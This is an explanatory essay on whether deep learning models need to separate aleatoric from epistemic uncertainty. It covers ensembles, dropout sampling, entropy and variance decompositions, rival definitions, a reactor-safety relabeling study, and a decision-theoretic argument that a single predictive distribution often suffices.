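# Do Deep Learning Models Need to Separate Aleatoric from Epistemic Uncertainty?

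## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and how does a neural network estimate them?

A machine-learning model can be uncertain about a prediction for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, which would limit even a perfect model to giving probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and a better-trained model would get the prediction right. The distinction is old in the study of probability, and it became popular in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) in the second half of the 2010s. Much of the field now holds that a trustworthy model must estimate the two separately. Critics argue that one well-made set of probabilities is enough for many decisions, that the distinction is ill-defined, or that current methods cannot separate the two.

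*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a coin toss and epistemic uncertainty with the meaning of a Swahili word. Nobody can do better than give heads and tails a probability of one half each, however many earlier tosses they have watched. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give one half each to "kichwa" meaning "head" or "tail", but they can look it up in a dictionary and learn that it means "head".

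Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that analysts attribute to noise or ambiguity in the outcome given the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the part they attribute to the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. The division depends on which inputs the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but become separable when a second is added, so a new feature can remove uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric. Researchers dispute whether the distinction is a fact about the world.

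### Predictive distributions and how to judge them

The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes for one input, after averaging over any uncertainty in the model itself. For example, a classifier might assign a scan a probability of 0.7 for "tumour" and 0.3 for "no tumour". Total uncertainty is the uncertainty in this distribution, whatever its source.

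Calibration, one of two standards for judging such probabilities that recur throughout the literature, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the scans that receive a 0.7, about 70% should turn out to show a tumour. Calibration is a weak standard on its own, because a classifier that gives every scan the overall tumour rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, also stress that a network can be accurate and still miscalibrated.

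A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The best known is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true probability of a tumour is 0.7. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88, compared with 1 for a forecast of 0.5 and 1.10 for a forecast of 0.9. The Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, is also lowest on average at 0.7. As Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out, the usual training loss for classifiers is already the logarithmic one, so ordinary training favours forecasts that match the true probabilities, without any added method for handling uncertainty.

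### Three ways to get a second-order distribution

An ordinary network outputs only one set of probabilities per input. If it gives 0.5, the output doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with the coin, or epistemic, as with the Swahili word. To separate the two, most methods produce a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses this idea to describe a range of techniques in the same terms. The techniques differ mainly in the source of the spread among the predictive distributions.

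An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Users average the networks' predictions and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights, each on the same data in a different random order, which made the networks differ enough to be useful. The traditional way to create variety is to give each network its own random resample of the data, but this made performance worse, probably because each network then saw only about 63% of the distinct examples. For numerical outcomes, each network predicts a mean and a variance. A common shortcut is to have each network predict only a single number and treat the spread of those numbers as the uncertainty, but on a toy problem this did worse than having each network learn a variance as well.

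Dropout sampling produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and computing that distribution exactly is infeasible for large networks. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that dropout training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process, which gave a reason to leave dropout on after training. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treats each run as one draw from the second-order distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues thought it more plausible to treat the runs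 as an ensemble with shared weights, at least where nobody has tuned the dropout rate to the data, because a posterior has to depend on the data.

Evidential networks avoid sampling. A single network, trained with a special loss function, outputs the parameters of the second-order distribution in one run. For a two-class task, the output might describe a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1, with a sharp peak at 0.5 for a case like the coin and a broad spread for a case about which the training data provide little information. This takes little compute, but the training data contain only outcomes, not second-order distributions, so the network has no direct target for the spread. Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses in which the width of the spread depends largely on the regularisation term of the loss.

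### Splitting the total

Suppose an ensemble of two equally weighted members classifies inputs into two classes. For input A, both members give class 1 a probability of 0.5. For input B, one member gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The average is 0.5 for both inputs, so the ensemble's predictive distributions are identical.

The usual measure of total uncertainty in classification is entropy, which is the logarithmic loss a forecaster expects to pay if the forecast is right. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For members with parameters $\theta$, the entropy decomposition is

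$$H[p(y\mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big] + I(y;\theta).$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which practitioners call aleatoric uncertainty. It is the uncertainty that would remain, according to the members' own forecasts, if someone revealed which member was right. The second term is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, which practitioners call epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much, on average, an observer would learn from the outcome about which member to believe. It is zero when all the members agree and is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is always at least as high as the members' average entropy.

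| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| First member's probability of class 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Second member's probability of class 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Averaged probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Aleatoric: average member entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.08 |
| Epistemic: mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.92 |

Input A corresponds to the coin, and input B is close to the Swahili word. No score that compares the averaged prediction with the outcome can distinguish them, because both inputs have a logarithmic loss of exactly 1 bit whichever class occurs.

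For numerical outcomes, variance usually takes the place of entropy. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out both versions side by side. The second follows from the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big).$$

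The average of the members' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. Say two networks predict how many minutes a delivery will take. For one address both give a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. The total variance is 25, all of it aleatoric. For another address one network gives a mean of 26 and the other 34, each with a standard deviation of 3. The average variance is now 9, the two means each lie 4 minutes from their average and so contribute 16, and the total is again 25. (Standard deviations do not add up in this way: 3 and 4 make 5.)

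The delivery example is a slightly less clean test than inputs A and B. The two addresses have the same predictive mean and variance, but the first distribution has a single peak at 30 and the second has a peak on either side of 30. A user who saw the full distributions could tell them apart without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A and B avoid this problem because, with two classes, a single probability determines the whole distribution.

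Depeweg and colleagues also tested the split on 750 training points drawn from a curve whose noise varied from place to place, with many points in three clusters and few in between. The epistemic estimate rose between the clusters, where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not reveal these gaps, because the varying noise obscured them. The quality of the split also depended on the approximation used. One setting of their training method gave a split close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the gold standard, but other settings did not.

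Both formulas are mathematically exact, but their terms may not measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named after. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, with limited data, the average member entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and sometimes a very poor one.

### How the separation came to seem necessary

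Machine-learning researchers distinguished aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty before deep learning researchers did. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point to a 2014 paper by Senge and colleagues, who estimated the two kinds separately for medical decisions. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the idea's popularity to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and two papers he co-wrote in 2017. Gal presented total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. He assigned most of the practical uses to the epistemic part, including warning a physician that a diagnostic system's prediction is a guess, choosing which examples an expert should label, and directing a learning agent's exploration. Aleatoric uncertainty included things like measurement error, which a better sensor could reduce but more data could not.

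*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought this view into computer vision. It opens with two failures. In 2016 an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and someone died. An image classifier had labelled two Black people as gorillas. Kendall and Gal suggested that these systems might have avoided disaster if they had assigned high uncertainty to their errors. They argued that aleatoric uncertainty matters where data are plentiful, because little epistemic uncertainty remains, and in real-time systems, because estimating it adds almost no computation. Epistemic uncertainty matters where data are scarce and where safety is at stake, because a system needs it to recognise situations unlike any in its training.

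Their experiments compared four versions of the same network: a baseline, one with aleatoric uncertainty, one with epistemic uncertainty and one with both. For the epistemic part they used dropout sampling with 50 runs per image. For the aleatoric part they had the network predict a variance for every pixel, and trained it with a loss of this form, where $s$ is the logarithm of the predicted variance:

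$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat{y})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s.$$

Suppose an estimate of depth is off by 4 metres. With a predicted variance of 1 the loss is 8, and with a variance of 16 it falls to about 1.9. Where the estimate is off by only half a metre, the larger variance raises the loss from about 0.1 to 1.4. The network therefore does best by predicting large variances only where it tends to make large errors, and those pixels then have less influence on its training. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation. (In the experiments they used absolute errors in place of squared ones, and for classification they adapted the idea by adding noise of a learned size to the class scores.)

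They tested the four versions on labelling objects in street scenes (the CamVid dataset) and indoor scenes (NYUv2), and on estimating depth from single photographs (Make3D and one other dataset). The labelling score, intersection over union, measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap, so higher is better. For the depth errors, lower is better.

| Version | CamVid overlap (%) | NYUv2 overlap (%) | Make3D relative error | Make3D root-mean-square error |
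|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| With aleatoric | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With epistemic | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 |

The gains in labelling are consistent but under one percentage point, and most come from the aleatoric part. On Make3D, the aleatoric version cut the relative error by about a tenth. Adding the epistemic part did not improve this further, and the combined version had the highest root-mean-square error of the four.

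All of these numbers measure the quality of the network's final prediction. The aleatoric version improved because its loss gave noisy pixels less weight in training, and the epistemic version improved because it averaged 50 runs. Neither gain required anyone to look at the two estimates separately or act on the difference between them. The table is therefore good evidence for modelling noise and for averaging, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

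When Kendall and Gal trained a depth network on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the fully trained network on the indoor images of NYUv2, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance barely changed. Both results are what we would expect from the definitions. The labelling network's results fit the definitions less well. On the unfamiliar indoor images, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal wrote that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such inputs. One of the reviewers for NIPS (2017) noticed the doubling and asked for an explanation.

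Kendall and Gal also ranked pixels by uncertainty and discarded the least certain. Accuracy on the remaining pixels improved in nearly the same way whether the model represented only aleatoric or only epistemic uncertainty. They inferred that when a model represents only one kind, its estimate partly compensates for the missing one. This suggests that either estimate may be enough for someone who only wants to know which predictions to distrust.

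Another reviewer recommended the paper but thought it had not really answered the question in its title. The reviewer argued that training a large network almost never reaches the true minimum of its loss, and that the resulting numerical error is a further source of uncertainty, which Kendall and Gal had left out. The objection had little effect on how others used the work. Jiménez and colleagues count almost 40,000 citations in total for the most prominent recent papers proposing ways to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that current epistemic estimates are incomplete, but even they open by calling the separation "essential for trustworthy supervised learning".

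A claim this broad can be tested only for a specific use, defined by the actions open to whoever receives the prediction and the loss from each action under each outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who favour the distinction, concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to make a prediction, but add that agents can often refuse, wait, or find out more. Inputs A and B have the same predictive distribution but different mixes of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a rule that relies only on that distribution must treat them alike. If the same action is best for both, separating the two kinds of uncertainty adds nothing to that use, but if the best action differs, the rule must be wrong on at least one of them.

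## Is the line between the two a fact about the world or a modelling choice?

Structural safety engineers were debating this question before deep learning took up the distinction. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. On this definition, two competent modellers can label the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong about the world. The paper defends the distinction because it shows which uncertainties someone could reduce, and because events that share an epistemic uncertainty may not be independent.

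### How the label moves

Suppose a hospital uses scans to predict whether a tumour will return, and half of the patients with a certain scan pattern relapse. The hospital has so many records of such patients that every member of an ensemble gives a relapse probability of 0.5, as for input A, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric under the entropy decomposition. But half of these patients carry a gene variant that the hospital doesn't record. Carriers relapse with a probability of 0.9 and the others with a probability of 0.1. If the hospital adds the result of a gene test to the model's inputs, the average entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The test therefore removes more than half of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty, none of which could have been removed by collecting more scans.

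Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, apply the law of total variance, which also splits an ensemble's variance, to features that nobody recorded. With $x$ for the recorded features and $z$ for an unrecorded one,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,z]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x])^2\big].$$

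For the hospital, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Without the gene test, all 0.25 counts as aleatoric. Relative to a model that has the test, the 0.16 is epistemic. But a new feature doesn't reduce the variance for every patient. If carriers relapsed with a probability of 0.5 and the others with 0.1, the variance would be 0.21 without the test and would rise to 0.25 for carriers with it. Gruber and colleagues conclude that one can separate the two kinds of uncertainty only for a given model and given data.

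A better sensor has the same effect as a new feature. In the original example, a gene test that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty, and a perfect one leaves 0.47. If the hospital can't afford the test, a modeller who follows Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen can reasonably call the uncertainty aleatory. If the price falls enough that the hospital can afford it, the same uncertainty becomes epistemic, even though the patients haven't changed.

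The choice of model can also change whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic. Suppose the hospital records two gene variants, all four combinations are equally common, and the probability of relapse is 0.9 for patients with exactly one variant and 0.1 for everyone else. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that here adds up a separate contribution from each variant, can do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone, because neither variant is informative on its own, and data from more patients won't help. A small neural network can learn the effect of the combination and reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

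Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from, which is a problem for the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the hospital. The training data contain only adults, for whom the probability of relapse is 0.5. In children, the same scan pattern means a relapse probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, depending on an unknown fact about the disease that has no effect on adults. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a child's scan has exactly the same split as input B, with 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Data from more adults will not reduce it, but observing one child's outcome cuts it to about 0.06 bits.

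Young uses this construction to prove that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is incompatible with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. In the example, the mutual information never shrinks as the training data grow. Young therefore treats reducibility as dependent on how data are acquired, and distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from the kind that only data from elsewhere would remove.

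The proof requires training data with no children at all, but the practical problem also arises when children are rare. With even one child per 10,000 patients, enough data would eventually settle the matter. A data set of 5,000 patients, however, would still have a 61% chance of containing no children.

### Is anything irreducible in principle?

None of this rules out a deeper boundary in nature. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the textbook examples don't reveal one. Coin flips, dice, thermal noise and turbulence all follow deterministic laws in classical physics, so an observer with complete information and unlimited computing power could predict them. The essay's only candidate for true randomness is quantum measurement, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics make even that deterministic. The essay still accepts the distinction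 as a tool for engineering. It says that people building a neural network should model sensor noise as a variance instead of trying to learn it away, as long as they recognise that they chose that level of description.

The essay's author calls it a "shitpost with a point", and the forum's moderators delisted it because a language model had drafted the text from the author's ideas. The replies include serious objections. One commenter argued that chaotic systems magnify microscopic differences, so quantum randomness can reach everyday events, perhaps even a coin flip. Another argued that predicting thermal noise would require measurements so precise that they are impossible even in principle. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also qualifies the view that everything depends on the model. It distinguishes noise that is irreducible for a chosen model from randomness built into a fundamental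 physical theory, and points out that "aleatoric" covers both.

Whether the line is a fact about the world or a modelling choice matters little for a neural network. The hospital's model receives only a scan, and the hospital can't act on what an ideal observer would know about every molecule in the patient. A more practical difficulty is that researchers disagree about the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" even when they agree on the inputs.

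### Rival definitions and the dispute over model bias

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects nine positions from the literature. The last two come closer to replacing the distinction than to defining it.

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | How many models the learner still thinks could fit the data |
| Epistemic | How much the plausible models disagree about the output |
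| Epistemic | How far the input lies from the training examples |
| Epistemic | What remains after subtracting aleatoric from total uncertainty |
| Aleatoric | The risk that the best model in a chosen class would still have with unlimited data |
| Aleatoric | The variance of the outcome at each input, excluding errors from too simple a model class |
| Both | Labels for which uncertainties a practitioner does and doesn't intend to reduce |
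| Neither | The specific causes of uncertainty matter more than the two labels |
| Neither | Each task needs its own measure of uncertainty |

To show that the definitions conflict, Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner with only two models left, one certain of class 1 and the other certain of class 0. Input B is a slightly milder version of this case. Its epistemic uncertainty is close to the maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain, because the learner has ruled out all but two. If measured by distance from the training examples, it could be high or low, depending on what data the learner has seen. The definitions give these different answers for the same learner and input even before estimation error is considered.

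Researchers also disagree about how to classify model bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over many retrainings of a model. The logistic regression above has a simple form of this bias because its model class can't represent the combination of the two gene variants, which adds 0.53 bits of uncertainty. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty by the best model in the class count those bits as aleatoric, since more data would never remove them. So do researchers who assume as an axiom that epistemic uncertainty disappears with unlimited data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that choosing a stronger model class can also reduce uncertainty, which would make the 0.53 bits epistemic. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the features and everything else as epistemic, so the bits would be epistemic under their definition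 too.

Deep learning researchers often set the matter aside because a large network can represent almost any function. Gruber and colleagues reply that this flexibility is enough only if the inputs include all the relevant features and contain no measurement error. (How much the bias of real networks distorts their uncertainty estimates is a separate, empirical question.)

### A statement of intent or a measurable quantity?

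One view is that people use the distinction only to communicate which uncertainty they plan to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues attribute this view to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, and add that a chatbot's uncertainty can change from epistemic to aleatoric simply because it stops asking follow-up questions. They would keep both terms but want anyone who uses them to state exactly what they mean and which task the estimate is for. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from a decision and its loss function. Uncertainty is then the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best, and its reducible part is how much they expect new data to lower that loss.

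A relative distinction can still be precise. Once the hospital has fixed its inputs, its class of models and the data it could collect, the amount by which that data would reduce its uncertainty is a definite number, even if it is hard to estimate. For the adult patients in the first example, that number is 0 bits for more scans and 0.53 bits for the gene test.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, make this dependence explicit. They derive measures of uncertainty from a choice of model and loss function, then track how the uncertainty changes with the data, the model's capacity and the available computation. They also report that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction and blame its alleged failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Some engineers defend it too. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability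 analysis*, hold that the two kinds have different sources and fundamentally different meanings. Their example is the wind load on a building. The wind varies at random, and engineers estimate its statistics from limited records. More records would improve those estimates but would not make the wind less variable.

Both conclusions allow the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to depend on the modeller's choices. They differ on whether the two terms are still worth using once the modeller has stated those choices. That depends partly on how much a different but equally reasonable choice would change the results.

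### What happens when analysts relabel their uncertainties

In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US National Research Council panel compared two ways of modelling earthquakes near a site in the eastern United States. Analysts can treat earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region, or they can model an unknown number of faults, each with an uncertain position, size and state of stress. Because so little is known about these faults, the total uncertainty and the average hazard estimate are about the same in both models, but the epistemic share is much larger in the second. The panel accepted that fixing a class of models gives the distinction "some stability", but warned that decisions based on the epistemic share would then rest on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

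A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study, *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012), tested how much such choices matter in a reactor safety analysis. It modelled a weld in a reactor's cooling system, where cracks can start and grow until the pipe bursts, and calculated the pressure that would burst the pipe after 60 years. Seven versions of the analysis kept each input's probability distribution the same and changed only the labels. One treated all the main inputs as aleatory, one treated them all as epistemic, and five were mixed. An eighth version also made the parameters of two input distributions uncertain.

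For each version, the researchers drew 3,000 sets of values for the epistemic inputs and, for each of these sets, 3,000 sets of values for the aleatory inputs, which gave nine million rupture pressures. When they pooled all of these, the labels made almost no difference. In the seven versions with identical input distributions, the share of runs in which a crack formed ranged only from 96.17% to 96.26%.

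The results changed when the researchers kept the two kinds apart. They averaged the rupture pressure over the aleatory draws and looked at how this average varied across the epistemic ones. The level that the average exceeds with 95% probability, which a cautious engineer might use, differed by more than 30 megapascals between versions, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. The labels have this effect because they determine what the analyst averages over. If the stress left by welding counts as aleatory, every average covers its full range, so the averages come out similar. They spread out if the stress counts as epistemic, because each average then uses a single value of it.

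Unwin and colleagues concluded that analysts who want to keep the distinction need a more consistent and defensible basis for classifying their inputs. Their evidence comes from one simplified model of one type of weld, with temperature and pressure held constant. They gave several inputs a range of plus or minus 10% because they had little published information on the real uncertainty. About 17% of the simulated welds had cracked through and so had a rupture pressure of zero, which made the lowest percentiles hard to compare. The researchers also acknowledged that the stability of the pooled result might seem trivial, since pooling ignores the labels. The study compared numbers a decision-maker might use rather than actual decisions, so it doesn't show that any plant would have been run differently.

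The earthquake panel suggested a boundary that depends less on the choice of model. A rational person should bet the same way on a coin before it is tossed and after it has landed but is still covered, even though the label has changed from aleatory to epistemic. For a building, the panel thought the average hazard is enough if engineers expect to learn little more during its lifetime. But if the hazard estimate might later rise above a legal limit and force an expensive retrofit, the owner should consider that possibility from the start. The decision then depends on how much of the total uncertainty new evidence might resolve while the building is in use, whether that uncertainty is now called aleatory or epistemic.

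## When is a single predictive distribution enough for a decision?

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient and has no time for further tests. Treatment always works and carries a loss of 10, counting money and side effects together. Leaving the disease untreated carries a loss of 100, and leaving a healthy patient untreated carries none. An ensemble predicts a 0.5 probability of disease (class 1) for each of two patients, whose scans are inputs A and B. Its members agree about A but contradict each other about B. A short proof shows that this difference doesn't affect what the doctor should do.

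### Why the second-order distribution drops out

Write $\ell(a,y)$ for the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $p(\theta)$ for the weight the doctor gives to member $\theta$. If the doctor knew that member $\theta$ was right, the expected loss of an action would be an average over outcomes:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\ell(a,y).$$

The doctor doesn't know which member is right, so the next step is to average over the members as well:

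$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\ell(a,y).$$

The loss depends on the action and the outcome but not on $\theta$. The doctor can therefore swap the two sums and move the loss outside the sum over members:

$$\sum_y \ell(a,y)\Big[\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\Big]=\sum_y \ell(a,y)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The expression in brackets is the predictive distribution. If two second-order distributions have the same average, every action has the same expected loss under both, so the same action is best.

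| Expected loss | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment, if the first member is right | 50 | 99 |
| No treatment, if the second member is right | 50 | 1 |
| No treatment, averaged over members | 50 | 50 |
| Treatment | 10 | 10 |

The doctor should treat both patients. In general, treatment is better whenever the predicted probability is above 0.1.

The doctor has to average the members' probabilities, though, rather than their decisions. Suppose three equally weighted members give probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01. Not treating has the lower expected loss under two of the three forecasts, so a majority vote would leave the patient untreated. But the averaged probability is 0.17, so the expected loss is 17 without treatment and only 10 with it.

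### Where the argument comes from

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the underlying view of probability, which defines a person's probability for an event by the bets that person would accept. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) gives the example of someone who thinks a politician has a 0.25 chance of re-election. This person's fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the politician wins is $25, whether buying or selling. Anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey treats probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this view, a coin toss and an election each get a single number, although only the coin has a long-run frequency.

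The statistician L. J. Savage turned this into a full theory of decisions in 1954, and considered whether it needed second-order probabilities. In the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) credits Max Woodbury with the main objection to them. If the probability of an event is uncertain, averaging over that uncertainty gives a "composite" probability that plays the same role as the original single number, and "nothing would have been accomplished". Savage also worried that second-order probabilities would lead to third-order ones, and so on. In one of his examples, which is very close to input B, a person can be sure that a penny has a probability of one half of landing heads on its first toss, and still be convinced that it is a trick coin that always lands the same way.

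Savage admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other method he knew of made this feeling precise.

Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, uses a die that may be loaded to defend averaging chance and belief together against the objection that they are different things. Someone who bets on a two in the tenth roll wins or loses according to that roll, not according to how often the die shows a two in the long run. The loading therefore affects the bet only through the probability of a two on that roll. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, agrees that nobody could tell from a single bet whether a person holds a second-order distribution or just its average. For Pearl, the difference is how easily further facts would change the person's mind. (Both papers date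 from the 1980s and went online in 2013.) Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, concluded more generally that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

The proof also suggests how to measure uncertainty. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, proposed that where the possible actions and their losses are known, the loss function should determine the measure. Philip Dawid later developed the idea, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* builds on both. The uncertainty in a predictive distribution $p$ is the expected loss of the best action:

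$$h[p]=\min_a \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\ell(a,y)\big].$$

If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, the best number is the mean of $p$, and its expected loss is the variance. If the action is to announce a distribution and the loss is logarithmic, the best choice is $p$ itself, and its expected loss is the entropy. Variance and entropy, the two standard measures of total uncertainty, are therefore the lowest expected losses in two particular decision problems. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows conversely that, under some regularity conditions, any concave measure of uncertainty is the lowest expected loss in some decision problem.

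For the doctor, $h$ is the smaller of 10 and $100p$, where $p$ is the probability of disease. It rises from 0 to 10 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.1 and then stays flat. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 have entropies of 1 bit and 0.47 bits, but the doctor's expected loss is 10 for both. Entropy is therefore a poor way to rank patients for this decision.

The same idea can be used to judge forecasts. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, Dawid and Musio (2014) score a forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were right. This scoring rule is proper because no action has a lower expected loss than the one chosen using the true probabilities. The extra expected loss from using the forecast instead is the regret. If the true probability of disease is 0.3, a forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.2 but has no regret, because the doctor still treats. A forecast of 0.05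 is off by only slightly more, 0.25, but it leads to no treatment and an expected loss of 30, so its regret is 20.

Inputs A and B differ in expected regret. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss that would remain if the learner knew the true probabilities before acting, and epistemic uncertainty as the rest of the expected loss. For input A, knowing which member is right wouldn't change the expected loss, so all 10 is aleatoric. For input B, a doctor who knew would have an expected loss of 10 if the first member was right and 1 if the second was, an average of 5.5. The other 4.5 is epistemic, and it equals the doctor's expected regret. But a doctor who has to act now can't avoid that regret, and not treating would increase it.

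### The conditions of the proof

The proof covers one decision at a time. It extends to many patients if their losses add up, but a separate predictive distribution for each patient is not enough if the loss depends on a combination of outcomes that share an unknown cause. The proof also assumes that the doctor cannot learn more before deciding. A test that revealed which member was right would be worth up to 4.5 for input B and nothing for input A. Finally, the proof assumes that the doctor treats known and unknown odds alike, but many people prefer known odds.

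For a single predictive distribution to be enough, the loss must depend only on the action and the predicted outcome. Suppose the ensemble members disagree about the biology of the disease, and the drug works only if the second member is right. Without treatment, the expected loss is still 50 for both patients. With treatment, it is 10 for the drug plus the expected loss from any disease the drug fails to cure.

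| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease before treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of disease after treatment | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| Expected loss without treatment | 50 | 50 |
| Expected loss with treatment | 35 | 59.5 |

The doctor should now treat patient A but not patient B, even though the two have the same predicted probability of disease. Predicting the probability of disease after each possible action would be a simpler way to guide this decision than separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Those probabilities would give the doctor everything needed to decide, without any second-order distribution.

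The loss must also be fixed by the time the doctor acts, but the people who train the model don't need to know it. A hospital where treatment carries a loss of 60 can use the same predictive distributions and leave both of the original patients untreated. A model that outputs only the most likely class doesn't allow this. It would label a patient with a 0.2 probability of disease "healthy", and a doctor who followed that label would face an expected loss of 20 instead of 10.

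The hardest condition to meet is that the predictive distribution must be trustworthy. The proof averages losses over the model's own probabilities, so if the model is wrong, the action with the lowest expected loss can be a bad one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, and that users need to check it against outside evidence.

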